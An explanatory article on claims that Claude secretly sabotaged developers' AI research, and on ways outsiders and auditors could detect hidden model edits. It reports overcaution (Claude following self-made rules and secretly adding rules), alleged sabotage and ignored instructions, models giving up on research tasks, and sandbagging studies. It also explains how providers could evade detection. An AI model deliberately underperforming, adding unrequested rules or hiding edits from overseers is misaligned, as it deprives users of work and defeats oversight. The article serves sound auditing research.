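Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, posted on 24 November that Claude would try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (Sanjit, 2026) reports that the post had nearly 3 million views. Schirano had written an add-on called DoNotSabotage that passes research tasks to OpenAI's or Google's models instead.

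Three days later a developer known as Astropulse, who makes AI tools for pixel art, compared two image models trained on his work. The one he had built with Claude looked worse after 24,000 training steps than the one he had built with Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000. He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects and concluded that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". He said that removing Claude's changes made his software 1.6 times faster.

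Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the audit found that Claude ignored an instruction about how to train on text descriptions. According to the report, Claude also failed to store a calculation that could have been reused, so the software repeated it at every step. Jake Kozloski, founder of the matchmaking company Keeper.AI, said that Claude had secretly added rules to a model of attraction that made it disregard users' stated preferences about skin colour.

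Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied on X on 28 November that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). He conceded that Anthropic had hidden some research safeguards for two days in June and called that a mistake. He thought many of the new reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude too strictly follows rules it has made for itself during a long task. He said Anthropic had seen this behaviour in its own work and in Claude Opus 5.5, which lacks the newer model's training limits.

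Anthropic announced those limits when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the passage describing them. During training, Anthropic held back gains in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Both models are roughly as good as Opus 5.5 at tasks such as improving language-model architectures and optimising kernels (small programs that run calculations on AI chips). Anthropic says it does not alter these skills while the models are running, and that the limits do not cover conventional machine-learning research, agentic programming or interpretability. A few subjects, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, also trigger a visible fallback to an older model.

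The June safeguard and the old system card made the denial harder to believe. Arbus blamed part of the alarm on screenshots of the outdated card. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the hidden safeguard as if it were still in force, more than five months after Anthropic withdrew it.

### Why a confession proves little

Some users treated Claude's apologies as proof of an undisclosed edit. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, objected that a model questioned after a long, disappointing conversation will almost always apologise, even for a good decision. If Claude confesses 90% of the time whether or not someone has edited it, a confession is no evidence either way.

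The model generates its explanation from the conversation and what it learned in training, neither of which normally includes the provider's list of active steering vectors. If a user asks why it sabotaged a project, the accusation becomes part of the text it uses to produce an answer.

Gemini Neon's audit is better evidence, because a second developer can check whether the code repeats a calculation. But a model asked to look for sabotage in a large codebase will nearly always find something odd. A fairer audit would mix projects written by Claude, Gemini and people, remove the names, and count the faults in each. Even if Claude's projects had the most faults, the count would not show why.

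At least four causes could leave the same slow training loop:

- A hidden edit made the model write worse code on this subject.
- The model made an ordinary error, perhaps because the project was unlike most of the code it had learned from.
- Anthropic's announced training limit affected work that the user considers ordinary machine learning.
- The model followed a rule of its own too strictly.

Cornelißen notes that Anthropic cannot rule out the third cause either, because the line between limited and unlimited skills is blurred. There may be other causes too. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Anthropic's system card shows Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user who saw this behaviour without having read the card could easily take it for a hidden block.

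#### An experiment that shrank

Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran a controlled comparison of Claude Code under two prompts. One said that its output would train a new model without human review, and the other left this out. With the first prompt, Claude initially seemed to take 42% longer and to produce 25% fewer kernels that beat PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Other researchers pointed out that Du had overlooked a 1,200-second time limit. In a larger run with 36 tasks, the gap in quality fell to 7%, which was not statistically significant. Claude had also written about a quarter more code when told that nobody would review it, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate reduction in effort.

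Du's result counts against the theory that Claude does worse work when it expects no review. It provides little evidence about whether there was a concept-triggered edit, because both versions of his prompt asked for the same kernels. An edit triggered by kernel work would have lowered both scores equally and left no gap between them.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one changed answer proves nothing. Statistical tests compare many. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set out the standard version in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to a hosted model and to a trusted reference copy, then calculates how far the two sets of answers differ:

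difference = (agreement within the hosted answers) + (agreement within the reference answers) − 2 × (agreement between the two sets)

Agreement is the average number of positions at which two answers have the same character or token. For example, when the only possible answers to a question are the single words "yes" and "no", the hosted model might reply "yes" 80% of the time and the reference copy 50% of the time. Two hosted answers then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two reference answers with probability 0.5, and one of each with probability 0.5. The difference is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the two models behaved identically, it would be zero apart from chance.

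To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, the tester can shuffle the labels "hosted" and "reference" many times and recalculate the difference after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected the median alteration in 77.4% of trials. The alterations included lower numerical precision, watermarks and further training. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from Meta's published weights. The test could not show whether a company had stored the weights at lower precision to save money, made a software mistake or edited the model on purpose.

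Comparing a deployed model with an unedited reference copy only works directly for models with public weights. For Claude or ChatGPT, the best available reference is a set of answers that the tester saved earlier. Comparing those with new answers can show that something changed between the two dates, but not that the first version was unedited.

### Tracking probabilities

Newer methods use the model's probabilities, which carry more information than the words it outputs. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 62% to 61%, a tester would need many thousands of answers to detect the change from the text alone, but some APIs report the probability directly.

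*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a 2025 study, monitored 189 endpoints by repeatedly requesting a single token of output and averaging the reported log probabilities, because these vary slightly between identical requests. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier tests. A provider can defeat it by withholding the log probabilities.

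*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) describes a test that starts by searching for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two best next tokens are almost tied. The software divides the tokens' scores by a setting called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies small changes in the scores. If an update raises one of two tied scores by 0.02, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5% at temperature 1, but from 50% to 88% at temperature 0.01. A few dozen one-token answers are enough to detect the larger shift. The method needs no reported probabilities and costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable text-only tests, but the tester must be able to set the temperature.

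These trackers detect edits to the weights very well. A merged adapter or a ROME edit usually shifts every answer a little, so almost any prompt can reveal it. But when an on-or-off steering trigger is inactive, the model computes exactly what it would without the edit, so a tracker that sends the same prompt, unrelated to the trigger, every hour for a year would find nothing.

### When the trigger is rare

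To catch such an edit, the tester has to set it off. If it acts on a share p of requests, the chance that at least one of n random requests meets it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, so p is 0.0003. The chance that at least one of 1,000 requests is affected is 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. For 10,000 requests, it is about 95%. The table compares this with prompts aimed at the right subject, assuming that either 5% or 50% of them set off the trigger.

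| Number of requests | Random traffic (0.03%) | Loosely aimed prompts (5%) | Well-aimed prompts (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 40% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 99.4% | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 26% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 10,000 | 95% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The random-traffic column overstates how easily an outsider can detect an edit, because outsiders cannot sample from all users' requests. A tester who sends 10,000 quiz questions may have no chance of triggering an edit about chip design.

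Encountering the edit is also much easier than noticing it. Suppose a model passes 80% of programming tasks and the edit lowers this to 50% on the requests it affects. In a random sample of 10,000 requests, about three are affected, and the edit lowers the overall pass rate by 0.009 percentage points. Chance alone moves that rate by about 0.4 points, over 40 times as much. Even a tester who knew the unedited pass rate exactly would need about 155 million requests for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the test would cost about $7.4 million if each request used 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

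An undisclosed edit is much easier to detect with prompts aimed at the subject it affects. If half of those prompts trigger the edit, the pass rate on that subject falls from 80% to 65%. Running 200 tasks before the edit and 200 after it would usually reveal a drop that large, for under $20.

#### Choosing what to compare

Someone who starts testing only after becoming suspicious has no earlier answers to compare with the new ones. They can instead compare the model's help on two matched tasks, such as speeding up the training of a language model and speeding up the training of a weather model with nearly identical code. If the help with the language model is much worse, the subject apparently matters. Running both tasks on other companies' models would help check whether the language-model task is simply harder.

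A matched test still cannot distinguish a hidden edit from a limit set in training. Anthropic says it trained Fable 5.2 to do relatively badly on kernels for AI chips, so a poor result there is expected even without a hidden edit. Comparing it with Mythos 5.2 would help a little. The two share the same underlying model, so a gap between them would suggest that something was added to Fable alone, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

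A tester who doesn't suspect an edit to any particular subject has to test many of them, which produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, tests of 1,000 subjects would flag about 50 even if nobody had edited anything. The tester can retest those 50 with new prompts. On average, the second round would still flag two or three by chance, so a third may be necessary.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests relying only on text are less effective when a provider swaps in another model for just some requests. To avoid detection, a provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and leave the edit off for them, so testers should keep some prompts private and send them from ordinary accounts.

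### Proof from the hardware

Remote attestation avoids the need to provoke an edit, because it checks what is running and ignores the answers. It relies on processors with a protected area whose memory the machine's operator cannot normally read or change. The check has four steps:

1. As the protected area starts, the processor calculates a digest of the software it loads.
2. The customer's computer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
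3. The processor signs the digest and the random number with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the digest with a list of approved ones.

The customer then encrypts the request so that only that protected area can read it. Without this encryption, the provider could show the customer an attested machine but process the request on a different one.

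To cover the model as well, the attested software has to compute a digest of the full manifest, the list of every file that shapes an answer. Adding one steering vector then changes the digest, even if the vector would act on only one request in a billion, so attestation is far better than any test of answers at detecting an edit with a rare trigger. However, attestation will miss the edit if the software can load the vector from a file that nobody measures.

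A digest identifies a configuration but doesn't describe what it does. If Anthropic had attested Fable 5 on launch day with the hidden safeguard in place, every customer's check would have passed. Attestation would have shown when the company replaced the safeguard, but someone trustworthy would still have had to inspect the first version to learn what it did.

The hardware is another weak point. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that an attacker could extract signing keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors by reading the traffic between processor and memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is hard for a stranger to get, but the provider or its cloud company owns the machines.

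Cryptographic checks can work without special hardware. *IMMACULATE* requires the provider to commit to a digest of its model and prove the computation on a small random sample of requests, which slows the service by less than 1%. This is effective against a company that cheats on a large share of requests, for example by serving a cheaper model. But the auditor, like any other tester, would often miss an edit that acts on 0.03% of requests, because a sample of 1,000 would include an affected request only about a quarter of the time.

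### Auditors with inside access

An auditor who can work with the weights and records is much more likely to detect an undisclosed edit than one with only an API. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

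Even outsiders with access to a model's internals may fail to detect an edit. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team, which could study the models' internals, could not reliably identify the ones that underperformed on purpose. Tests of answers alone failed when the altered model convincingly imitated a weaker one. A provider that wanted to hold back help on one subject would probably aim for the same kind of imitation, since the poor answers would look like real limits in the model's ability.

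The auditors in both games had to work out what was wrong from the models themselves. An auditor of a real provider could start by checking the live configuration against the change records. If the auditor found an unexplained vector, they could remove it from a test copy and rerun the same prompts to see what it does. Outsiders cannot run this test on a hosted model.

This kind of audit covers only the servers inspected on a particular day. The company could remove an edit before the visit and restore it afterwards, so either visits need to be unannounced or the auditor needs digests that the company lodged between visits.

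### Asking the model whether someone is steering it

A steered model might also notice the edit and report it. In a controlled experiment, researchers can check this report, unlike an ordinary confession, because they know whether they changed the activations.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could detect changes to their own activations. He recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models, reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The model didn't notice injections that were too weak, and its answers became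 garbled when they were too strong.

How often a model detects an injection can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which detected only 0.3% of injections without an explanation of how such introspection might work. When they added an accurate explanation to the prompt, detection rose to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even without the explanation, the middle layers carried signs of the injection, but these faded in the final layers, before the model produced its answer.

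Training helps models detect steering more reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report when they were being steered. The best model detected 95.5% of injected concepts it had not seen in training and named 71.2% of them, with no false alarms on unsteered examples.

| Model and preparation | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
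| Claude Opus 4.1, no special training | About 20%, with the concept named | None in 100 trials |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights, plain prompt | 0.3% | Few |
| The same Qwen model, with an explanation of introspection | 39.2% | 0.6 percentage points more |
| Best open model trained to report steering | 95.5% | None on the unsteered examples |

These rates are less useful when an edit affects few requests. Suppose a model detects 39.2% of injections and raises a false alarm on 0.6% of other requests. If an edit affected 300 of a million requests, the model would report about 118 correctly and about 6,000 wrongly, so about 2% of its reports would be true. Opus 4.1 could have a similar problem even though it raised no false alarms in 100 trials, because that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

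The experiments also made the task easier than it would be for a customer. The researchers asked about steering while they were steering. In a deployed model, steering triggered by chip design questions may be inactive when a customer asks "Is anyone steering you?", so "no" would be accurate. A vector meant to make answers vague could also make the model's answer about steering vague. And the provider can train a model to deny being steered as easily as Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained theirs to report it. Such reports are most useful to a provider's own staff or an auditor, who can check them against the log.

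### What can be checked today

Outsiders are well placed to catch changes that affect everyone and to test specific public promises, but they will struggle to show that no hidden edit exists or to explain a single bad answer.

| Claim | What an outsider can do now | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A company serves the open-weight model it names | Compare its answers with those from the public weights | Attestation covering the whole configuration |
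| A hosted model has not changed since last month | Disprove it with a tracker; a steady result does not prove it | Digests of the live configuration on both dates |
| The model got worse at one subject | Repeat saved prompts on that subject | The provider's old and new versions, side by side |
| Fable 5.2 is about as good as Opus 5.5 at optimising kernels | Run both on the same private tasks | The outside test is enough |
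| The safeguard on frontier AI work always gives notice | Confirm that notices appear; a missing one is hard to recognise | The trigger log and the code that sends the notices |
| No hidden edit acts on any subject | Very little | The full configuration, matched to the change records |
| An edit caused this particular bad answer | Very little | The trigger log for that request |
| Nobody trained Claude to sabotage research | Look for a pattern of damage, without learning the motive | Training data, training instructions and staff records |

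The developers who accused Claude made claims of the last two kinds. Arbus asked them to send Anthropic each session's ID number. This is the right evidence to start from, because Anthropic can use it to look up whether a safeguard acted, but it means the accused company would be checking the claims against itself. Astropulse said he would stop using Anthropic's models until the matter was "provably resolved". That would require someone outside Anthropic to read the log entry for his session and check that nobody had altered it.
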